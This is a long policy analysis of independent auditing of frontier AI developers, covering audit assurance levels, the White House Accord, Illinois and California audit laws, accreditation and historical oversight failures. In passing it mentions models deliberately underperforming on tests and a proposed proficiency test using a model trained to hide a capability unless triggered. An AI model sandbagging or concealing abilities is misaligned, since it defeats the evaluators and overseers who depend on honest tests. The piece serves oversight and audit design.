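| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system, mostly through black-box access, which means sending it prompts and reading the output. The auditor gets more access than a customer and can try several versions of the model, switch off the filters and read the model's written reasoning. The company also provides some internal documents, interviews with key staff and written statements about how it trained the model. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with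 new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust and would probably not discover a second, undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets partial access to the model's internal workings, along with samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and the company's full safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for signs that the model deliberately underperformed, and confirms that customers are getting the model it examined. It also compares written procedures with what staff say they do. The auditor might then be able to report that the company's test results were reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure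 for this model.

AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor could expect to catch a company reporting only its favourable results, so the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most useful one for checking the claims in a system card. But an AAL-2 auditor still works from samples. Suppose a developer made 200 exceptions to its safety rules in a year, four of them reckless, and the auditor reads 20 at random. The auditor has about a 65% chance of missing all four. If the developer picks the 20, the auditor may well have no chance of finding any of them.

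An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything, including the company's model weights, training data and internal messages about safety, and follows major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring tracks the company's computing use and changes in how its models behave. The auditor could then state, for instance, that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. Any certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself, would remain possible. Brundage and colleagues also insist that someone other than the audited company must pay for audits at this level.

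AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat. Chips would have to prove what software they were running, and logs would show any attempt to alter them. Inspectors would arrive unannounced and take some chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms treaty, and suggest the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety rules. In January, they thought AAL-4 was infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

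They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, perhaps those that have been within three months of the best during the past year. They expect some future systems to need the higher levels and want the leading companies to start trials now, but they do not say when anyone should move to those levels. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers access similar to that of its own staff, which is well beyond what AAL-1 requires.

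### One safety claim at the lowest and highest levels

A developer might sell a filtered model to the public and offer the unfiltered version to approved biologists, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The developer might then claim that only approved users can use the model without its biology safeguards.

An AAL-1 auditor tests the public version for three weeks. The model answers dangerous questions with the filters off and refuses nearly all of them with the filters on. The auditor also reads the approval policy, interviews the manager who runs it and receives a signed statement that nobody else can use an unfiltered copy. The auditor can report that the filters worked on the public version during those three weeks, and that an approval procedure exists on paper. But the word "only" in the developer's claim still depends on the signed statement. A sales team could have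 given an important customer an unfiltered preview without the auditor knowing.

At AAL-4, auditors would have reliable logs of every model running in the developer's data centres. They could compare each use of the unfiltered model with the list of approved biologists, question staff without warning and follow up tips from whistleblowers. They could then conclude that nobody outside the list had used the model on the developer's hardware, even if managers had tried to hide such use. Theft would be harder to rule out. Brundage and colleagues point out that somebody could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a copy running elsewhere would leave no trace in the logs. The auditors could only say how well the developer guarded against theft.

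Neither auditor could promise that the filters would withstand a trick that nobody had tried yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about what happens outside its settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Higher levels include more thorough testing, but they mainly reduce the need to trust the company, and AAL-4 does not mean near certainty that a model is safe.

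### AVERI and the demand for audits

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 to promote this kind of auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that researches standards and policy, builds tools for auditors and runs pilot audits with companies. It does not plan to become a large audit firm. One of its tools, BenchRisk, rates the quality of AI benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a developer's secret tests and tell the public how good the tests are without revealing their contents.

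AVERI staff helped write the AEF-1 standard, which Brundage regards as an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" that settles practical questions, such as when auditors may learn how a company trained its model and whether they should work on company laptops.

By January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to support 14 staff, according to The Decoder. The donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, current and former employees of frontier developers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. No donor provides most of the money. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and two other companies have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage discloses all this. The AI Underwriting Company has a commercial interest in his arguments, though none of this makes them wrong.

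Most developers have no legal duty to buy this kind of audit, so the proposal relies first on their customers to demand it. A bank, for example, could refuse to buy an unaudited model for important work. Manufacturers of electrical goods similarly pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products because buyers avoid uncertified ones.

Insurers could have a similar effect. Some have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and others sell special cover for it. An insurer could charge less to a business that uses an audited model, or refuse to insure a developer without an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI, because a business that doesn't know whether its policy covers AI has less reason to pay for protection. Investors could also ask for an audit before they fund a developer.

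These pressures are probably weakest for the most dangerous risks. A hospital cares a lot about whether a model recommends the wrong dose, but much less about whether a stranger could use the same model to make a pathogen, since the hospital would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance works better for everyday faults than for the deep uncertainties of frontier development, and that Safe Superintelligence, a developer that does not prioritise selling products, has few customers to satisfy. They therefore want governments to require audits when buying AI for fields such as health and defence, and they discuss laws that would require audits more generally.

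### The White House Accord

Political pressure has since moved faster than the market. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

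1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as people intend, during both training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and commits the company to ensuring that its models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
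4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord partly resembles the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. The controls apply during training, so the external auditor should have reason to look at models before release. The auditor's findings also go to directors, who can overrule a manager in a hurry to launch.

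However, the auditor's task is narrower. A company with weak controls could pass if those controls operated as it intended. An auditor could also complete the task without checking any published claim, such as Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. The four layers also don't mention model theft or harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, both of which Brundage and colleagues would include.

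According to the National Law Review, the signatories did not define who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, which methods to use or what a report should contain. They need not publish the results, and the law does not penalize a company that ignores its commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories also did not specify a level of assurance, so one company could announce a successful audit after three weeks of prompting a model and another after a year of full access.

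Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it has a stake in the answer, but the accord does not provide one.

The board committee's duties are equally vague. If the auditor reports that a safeguard has failed, the committee must ensure that the company repairs it, but there is no deadline and no requirement to delay a release in the meantime. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A committee that could halt a release would be one such tool.

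The government has since added dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by then. Some auditors may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards for the controls they are supposed to assess.

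The accord ends by suggesting that the four layers may eventually be worth turning into law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counting from its announcement on 4 October, that report is due around the start of February, probably too soon to learn much from the first audits.

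### Who would do the work

The 31 December deadline gave six large companies four weeks to find auditors in a field that is still very small. A thorough audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, information security, corporate governance and sometimes biological weapons. Brundage had warned in January that rising demand could lead auditors to churn out low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines.

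Even at several million dollars a year, an AAL-3 audit would cost little compared with what a leading developer spends on training models, so money is not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues focus instead on the supply of people to do the audits.

One proposal is to start by combining organisations that each have part of the expertise. A large accounting firm knows how to examine records and interview staff, a security firm can try to break into the servers, and a small non-profit can test the model for dangerous biological capabilities. One lead auditor would hire the others and take responsibility for the result. This arrangement could be set up fairly quickly, because accounting and security firms already exist. It would do less to relieve the shortage of people who can test a frontier model well, and several companies might want the same biologists.

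Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to increase the number of auditors. It would offer a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus specialist qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work and learn on the job. California has already passed a law to create a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but listing evaluators does not train new ones.

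Universities are the largest untapped source of auditors. Many professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students already have the technical skills and could audit part-time after some extra training. Brundage and colleagues admit that this raises a revolving-door problem. A doctoral student who audits OpenAI in the spring may want a job there in the autumn, which could influence the report.

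The rules on existing ties to developers would depend on each person's role. A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company under audit. Other team members would have to disclose their shares, and a recent employee could take on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. These rules are less strict than excluding everyone with ties, but they keep useful experts available. With so few people to choose from, the compromise seems reasonable for now, provided that readers of the audit report can see who had which ties.

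Legal risk may also deter auditors. A small non-profit that publishes an honest but damaging finding could face a lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it might sensibly avoid the most dangerous systems, which most need auditing. Brundage and colleagues want laws to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The protection would have to be limited, or an injured person might find that neither the developer nor the auditor was liable. Developers could offer some protection now by promising in their contracts not to sue auditors or suspend their accounts over honest findings.

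Better tools would let each auditor do more by rerunning tests, searching logs and raising an alert when a model changes, which leaves people free for interviews and difficult judgements. Brundage and colleagues also want public reports, at least every quarter, on how many audits the field can carry out and how good those audits are. One measure they propose is whether separate auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Governments could use the reports to set requirements that the available auditors can meet. None of this will produce many new experts in a few weeks, so most of the auditors hired for the December deadline will probably come from existing firms, and their first audits are unlikely to go far beyond AAL-1.

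## The case for private verifiers licensed or accredited by the state

Under the White House Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. Some people propose keeping the auditors private but letting the state decide who may audit and bar those who do it badly. California and Illinois both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, though neither adopted the whole proposal.

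### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in oversight. A government would decide what outcome it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them, but could choose which. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and run the tests. The government would check whether they were achieving the outcome and could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

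Suppose a government wanted to limit the chance that a released model helps a novice make a biological weapon. One private regulator might run laboratory trials with volunteers before each release, and another might install software at the developer to look for suspicious requests. The government would not have to know beforehand which method worked better, but it would have to measure the results.

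England and Wales have a similar arrangement for lawyers. A public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees several approved regulators, and some firms that handle house sales can choose between two of them.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that industry self-regulation is not accountable to voters. Under their plan, elected governments set the goals and specialists choose the methods. Developers could choose among verifiers, unlike under proposals for a "FINRA for AI", since a broker who finds FINRA slow or incompetent cannot switch to a competitor. Competing verifiers have a reason to fund research, because a faster or more accurate test can win them clients. Officials can compare several methods in use before committing to any. A verifier licensed in several countries could also spare developers from repeating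 the same tests in each.

Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that met their safety and security standards. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing their models.

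Certification would make developers' liability more predictable. If a customer uses a model to commit fraud, a jury may decide years later whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, and nobody can say today what it will decide. A certificate would largely settle the question in advance. This protection is worth little to developers if judges rarely hold them responsible for what their customers do. The more often judges do, the more developers would want a certificate, but a careless certifier could then deprive injured people of their best chance of compensation.

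### When the threat of losing a licence works

A developer that can choose its verifier may prefer the most lenient one, and verifiers that need the business will know this, so competition could make oversight worse. Supporters of licensing reply that a verifier that goes easy on one client risks its whole business, because the state can withdraw its licence. This reply holds only if the state can detect leniency and can bear the consequences of punishing it.

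When harms are common, the state can judge verifiers by outcomes. If self-driving cars approved by one verifier crash twice as often as those approved by others, the state can see this in the crash figures fairly soon. Catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose the government tolerates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, and a lenient verifier lets its client's risk rise to 1%. There is still a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of ten years without a catastrophe, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the verifier was strict enough. The state would have to inspect the verifier's work by reading its files, repeating some of its tests and asking what it had left out. A small staff could do this if it were expert enough.

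The state also needs other verifiers that can take over the work. If only three verifiers understand frontier models and one loses its licence, its clients may have to stop releasing models until the others have time for them. A government that wants to avoid this delay will be tempted to overlook the verifier's faults. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on one kind of work, would help because officials are more likely to use a penalty that doesn't disrupt the whole industry.

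Finally, developers must have something to lose when their verifier loses its licence. If oversight is voluntary, they can go without a verifier. But if all of that verifier's certificates lapse, and developers need a certificate to operate or to keep their legal protection, they have a reason to avoid verifiers that seem likely to get into trouble. All of this is harder in the frontier market, because it has only a few large developers and a verifier might depend on one or two of them for most of its income.

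### What the states enacted

A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 comes closest to the licensing model. According to *SB 813* (2026), a state bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations", set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General. Even this draft would have verifiers check compliance with a law, whereas Hadfield and Clark want them to devise the rules.

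Illinois is the only state that requires audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It does not license the auditors. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year.

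California did roughly the reverse on 9 September, when the governor signed two bills that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as independent verification organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, who introduced the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework.

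| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, annually from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who qualifies as auditor | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety | Anyone who registers; compulsory from 2029 for audits of controls needed to comply with state law | An auditor that the agency designates, under criteria due by 2028 |
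| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; pay cannot depend on the result | No interest likely to impair independence; no auditing one's own work; no job talks with the client during the audit; a 12-month wait for former staff who worked on the subject | No operational dependence on the client; fees at market rates that do not depend on the result |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The auditor's registration details; the audit report goes to the client | The criteria for designation; verifiers report yearly to the agency and legislature on methods and funding |
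| Penalties | For the developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | For the auditor: removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | For the verifier: suspension or loss of designation |
| Liability protection | None | None | None, but a court may consider the audit |

The Illinois audit could cover the claims in a system card. The auditor must report on compliance with section 10 of the Act, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have grounds to examine whether a claim such as "this model has not reached CB-2" is misleading. The Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor might conclude only that the developer had a reasonable basis for its claim, though even that would give readers of system cards more assurance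 than they get now.

The penalties are small for companies this large. The engrossed Illinois bill caps the penalty for a first violation, including failure to have an audit, at $1 million. That is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost, and at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered. Only the Attorney General can sue. A developer would probably worry more about admitting to customers that it had skipped a compulsory audit than about the penalty.

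The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the draft of 11 May, would have started audits a year earlier than the signed Act does. It required auditors to follow best practices, but not to prove their competence or avoid a financial interest in the developer. The Act added those two requirements, which are clear improvements. Other changes favoured developers. The draft required auditors to report any non-compliance they identified, while the Act requires them to report "material deviations". The Act also lets developers forbid auditors to take notes or remove documents.

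The signed Act also gives the state less access to audit reports than the May draft did. Under the draft, officials could read the report with only the redactions that federal law required. The Act lets the developer also remove trade secrets and details that might endanger cybersecurity or public safety. A separate clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some of them. But if a developer insists on its redactions, the Attorney General may not see everything the auditor found.

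California lawmakers removed much of SB 813 over the summer. The June draft created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and a stricter one for models that substantially exceeded it. Independent verification organisations would have applied the stricter set. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The signed text has no commission and no second tier. According to the chaptered law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers whether they have enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest properly. The law keeps Hadfield and Clark's idea that private bodies should devise the methods, but sets no required outcome to judge those methods against.

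Early versions of SB 813 in 2025 were closer to Ball's plan and would have helped certified developers defend themselves against injury claims. Under the signed law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This protects injured people from a carelessly issued certificate but gives developers less reason to seek one.

AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker before it was signed. Earlier versions, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have taken effect in 2027 and barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars job talks only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to work for the developer as soon as they finish.

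Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent. An applicant submits a description of up to 500 words, a list of any accreditations and an account of its methods, and the state publishes these with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the law's independence rules by following their profession's own, and the agency refers those who break the law to the state's Board of Accountancy. Even a simple register can be expensive to run. *AB 1405* (2025), by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, gives the agency's estimate that the version of the bill then under discussion would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

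A developer could combine the laws by hiring a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit. The designation would be good evidence of competence, and California could withdraw it if the audit was poor. But Illinois would not have to reject the auditor, and California would not necessarily learn how the audit went.

### How accreditation works

Accreditors normally assess an auditor against a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17029 covers bodies that verify claims. The accreditors themselves follow ISO/IEC 17011.

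An auditor seeking accreditation to verify claims about AI models would send the accreditor its procedures, its staff's qualifications and its safeguards against conflicts of interest. Assessors would visit its offices, read old files and watch its staff carry out a real audit. People not involved in the assessment would then decide whether to accredit it, and for which kinds of work. The assessors would return at least every two years, and the full process would be repeated within five. If the auditor's work deteriorated, the accreditor could suspend it, withdraw its accreditation or narrow the work it could do.

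Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which several of them analyse the same sample and the organiser compares their answers. An accreditor could test AI evaluators in a similar way. It could train a model to hide its skill at chemistry unless prompted in a particular way, give the model to five evaluators and see which of them find the skill. This would test their ability to detect hidden capabilities more directly than a review of their paperwork.

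Accredited certification already exists for how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how they should do so, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those who certify organisations against it. Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. But that standard covers whether a company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. It contains no threshold for dangerous capabilities and no method for finding out whether a model has reached one, so the certificate does not show whether Anthropic is right about CB-2.

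ISO/IEC 17029 is a better fit because it concerns claims, but it leaves the method of checking them to a separate programme for each subject. Frontier AI appears to have no widely accepted programme. The AEF-1 standard could supply part of one, since it covers matters such as the time and access evaluators need. The hardest part of writing one would be agreeing on what evidence is enough to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

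This is a problem for Illinois, where audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures. The groups were opposing AB 1405, but Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, largely agree. The first Illinois auditors will probably borrow standards from accounting and information security, which offer little help in judging whether a model's biology test was hard enough.

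### Boilers and breast implants

Europe has long relied on private inspectors. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, local boiler owners responded by founding a society in 1866 to inspect and insure boilers. Similar societies spread across Germany, and governments came to accept their inspections in place of those by state officials. The societies developed into the technical inspection associations known as TÜV, whose successors now certify products ranging from lifts to medical devices.

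Private inspection suited boilers. They exploded often enough for engineers to learn why, and an inspector could see corrosion or test a safety valve. The owner could also lose his building and workers in an explosion, so he had a strong reason to want an honest inspection. A frontier developer has less reason to want an honest inspection of its most dangerous capabilities, since most of the victims of an engineered pandemic would be people outside the company.

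Medical devices are a closer comparison. Before selling a high-risk device in the European Union, the manufacturer must choose and pay a "notified body", a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such products. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system from the late 1990s.

In 2010 French government inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Staff had hidden the industrial gel before TÜV Rheinland's visits. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

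TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times in ten years and announced every visit. It did not examine the implants or PIP's business records. One victim argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read such records, although they had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV Rheinland's liability, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that it had been negligent.

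The affair is strong evidence that official designation doesn't stop fraud. TÜV Rheinland had experience, qualified staff and a public authority's approval, but it checked whether PIP's system looked sound during visits that PIP expected. An AI developer could similarly show an auditor complete records for its official models without disclosing a version that performed worse in safety tests. Records of computing use would be the equivalent of PIP's invoices. An Illinois auditor could ask for them because the Act grants access to everything "reasonably necessary", but the Act's audit section does not mention surprise visits.

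However, most notified bodies did not certify a fraud on this scale, and the EU kept private certification. It required surprise audits at least once every five years and made every notified body apply for designation again under stricter rules. Fewer bodies qualified, manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines because it feared a shortage of medical devices. The EU could not raise its standards quickly without running short of certifiers, even though it started with far more of them than frontier AI has auditors. A regulator of AI auditors may therefore find it hard to carry out a threat to withdraw licences.

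### Insurers as verifiers

Like the Mannheim society, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in the same year, combined inspection with insurance by sending engineers to examine the boilers it insured. An insurer has a better reason to be strict than most auditors do, because it has to pay for the damage if a boiler explodes, while an auditor gets its fee either way.

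The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors, is trying to repeat this with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). An auditor examines the controls of the business that makes or uses the agent, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take actions it shouldn't. The results help determine whether the business can buy insurance and at what price. If certified agents keep causing claims, the insurer loses money and has a reason to tighten the standard without waiting for a legislature.

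AIUC-1 also requires safeguards against catastrophic misuse, but insurers learn mostly from claims, and nobody has filed a claim for an AI catastrophe. A single flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas one boiler explosion does not make another more likely.

Insurers also have too little incentive to prevent the largest catastrophes, because their losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose a developer has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, its policy covers $1 billion, and a $5 million audit would halve the risk. The audit would be well worth its cost to society, since it would reduce the expected damage by $50 million a year. But it would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it. The developer may not either, if the damage would bankrupt it anyway.

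A law could require much more insurance, but private insurers may refuse to sell it. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators have had to buy as much private insurance as the market will offer, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. The insurers send their own engineers to the plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors and keeps federal inspectors at every operating site.

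## Whether private checking works without a public regulator above it

An American nuclear plant answers to private insurers, to a private institute that reviews how its staff work, and to a public regulator that can shut it down. Private bodies are starting to check frontier AI developers too, but the United States has no public regulator for these companies. In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), Graham Steele, a former senior US Treasury official, draws on the history of finance to argue that an industry body could do a narrow part of AI regulation but must not replace public oversight.

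### A small part or the main part

Steele asks who should decide when and how companies deploy AI models. Testing can inform that decision but cannot settle it. Evaluators might agree that a new model would double a novice's chance of making a known weapon, from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000, and still disagree about releasing it, because that depends on how much danger the public should accept in return for better software. A board that developers fund has no special right to decide this, and its members would profit from the model's release. Steele also fears rules that protect a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his conclusion that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework".

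Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is harsher. In *Slippery slop*, she calls outsourcing regulation to AI companies a clear mistake. Her example is Meta, which began experimenting with ways to govern itself around 2018. Almost a decade later, jury trials revealed that it had been concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers.

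People on the other side mostly doubt that the government is competent. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* claims that nobody in government can or should work out the rules. Dean Ball, who proposed voluntary private certification in 2025 and has worked in the White House, gives better evidence. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he says does not represent OpenAI's views, he writes that in June 2026 companies in effect needed the government's permission to release their best models, but officials did not know what a company had to do to get it. The administration had dismissed a new head of its AI testing centre within days, and the centre's staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under an order to stop work.

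*Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that organised self-regulation will become a main way of governing AI in the near term, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules and penalties.

Ball's examples show that a system which depends on a competent agency can fail quickly when the agency is in disarray. They are mostly of political mismanagement, which another administration could correct, so they don't show that a government could never hire good testers.

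City Journal's case also has a gap. It quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies govern themselves partly to stave off government intervention, but they have that motive only if they believe the government could intervene. The early architects of American securities regulation relied on such a threat. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they thought the government should keep a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", and hope never to fire it. But the industry's bodies left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change their rules. FINRA, which inspires plans for AI, therefore grew out of a lighter system that Congress had found inadequate.

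### Nasdaq's missing prices

Even the stronger system failed under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed its dealers. Each dealer quoted one price for buying a share and a slightly higher price for selling it, and made money from the difference. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. The NASD had to make sure dealers competed honestly over these quotes.

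In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between the best buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Buying 1,000 shares and selling them again therefore cost an investor at least $250, compared with $125 at a gap of one eighth. After newspapers reported the study, dealers in Microsoft and several other large stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths, and the gaps shrank by nearly half. This sudden change would be hard to explain if the dealers had already been competing.

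In its own 1996 report, the SEC found that the NASD had known about the dealers' convention for years without properly investigating it, and that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD's discipline. The SEC censured the NASD and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The NASD also separated its regulatory arm from the market and gave the public more seats on its boards. The Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers, and investors recovered about $1 billion in a separate lawsuit.

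This is good evidence for Steele's argument, because the NASD's members had little reason to expose a practice that enriched them, and it took public authorities to change the organisation. But the SEC, which supervised the NASD, had not found the problem either. The professors found it because anyone could obtain the dealers' quotes, whereas outsiders cannot examine test results that a developer has never published.

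### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff ran a brokerage that was a member of FINRA, which was responsible for checking that its members obeyed securities law and treated customers fairly. He also ran a fraudulent investment business that had promised its clients about $65 billion by the time he confessed in December 2008. Two months later, the SEC accused Allen Stanford, who owned another FINRA member, of running a fraud of about $7 billion. Stanford's brokers had sold customers certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua.

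FINRA asked a committee of its board to find out what its examiners had missed. The committee reported in 2009 that between 2003 and 2005 FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities, and therefore that FINRA had authority over them. In 2007 FINRA fined Stanford's firm $10,000 for misleading advertising of the certificates, and the fraud continued. In Madoff's case, examiners had seen facts they should have asked more about, but he ran the fraud through his advisory business, which was outside FINRA's authority.

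An AI auditor could easily face a similar boundary. If its contract covers only a released model, it may think a troubling sign from an unreleased one is outside its job. The committee wanted Congress to extend FINRA's authority to investment advisers, but wider authority would not have been enough, because examiners also needed to follow warnings wherever they led.

The public regulator, the SEC, did no better. *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* (Irwin, 2012) cites the SEC inspector general's report on the agency's failure to uncover Madoff's fraud. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, but its investigators never checked with an independent party whether he had made the trades he reported. He had made none for his clients. SEC examiners in Texas had also suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme as early as 1997. These cases are strong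 evidence that private examiners can miss an enormous fraud, but much weaker evidence that a public agency above them will catch it.

### Boeing's delegates

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for binding regulation of AI modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Michael Hiltzik discusses this proposal in his Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) and observes that American regulation has nearly always come well after the harm. The FAA is a respected regulator, but its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a public agency can come to depend on the company it regulates.

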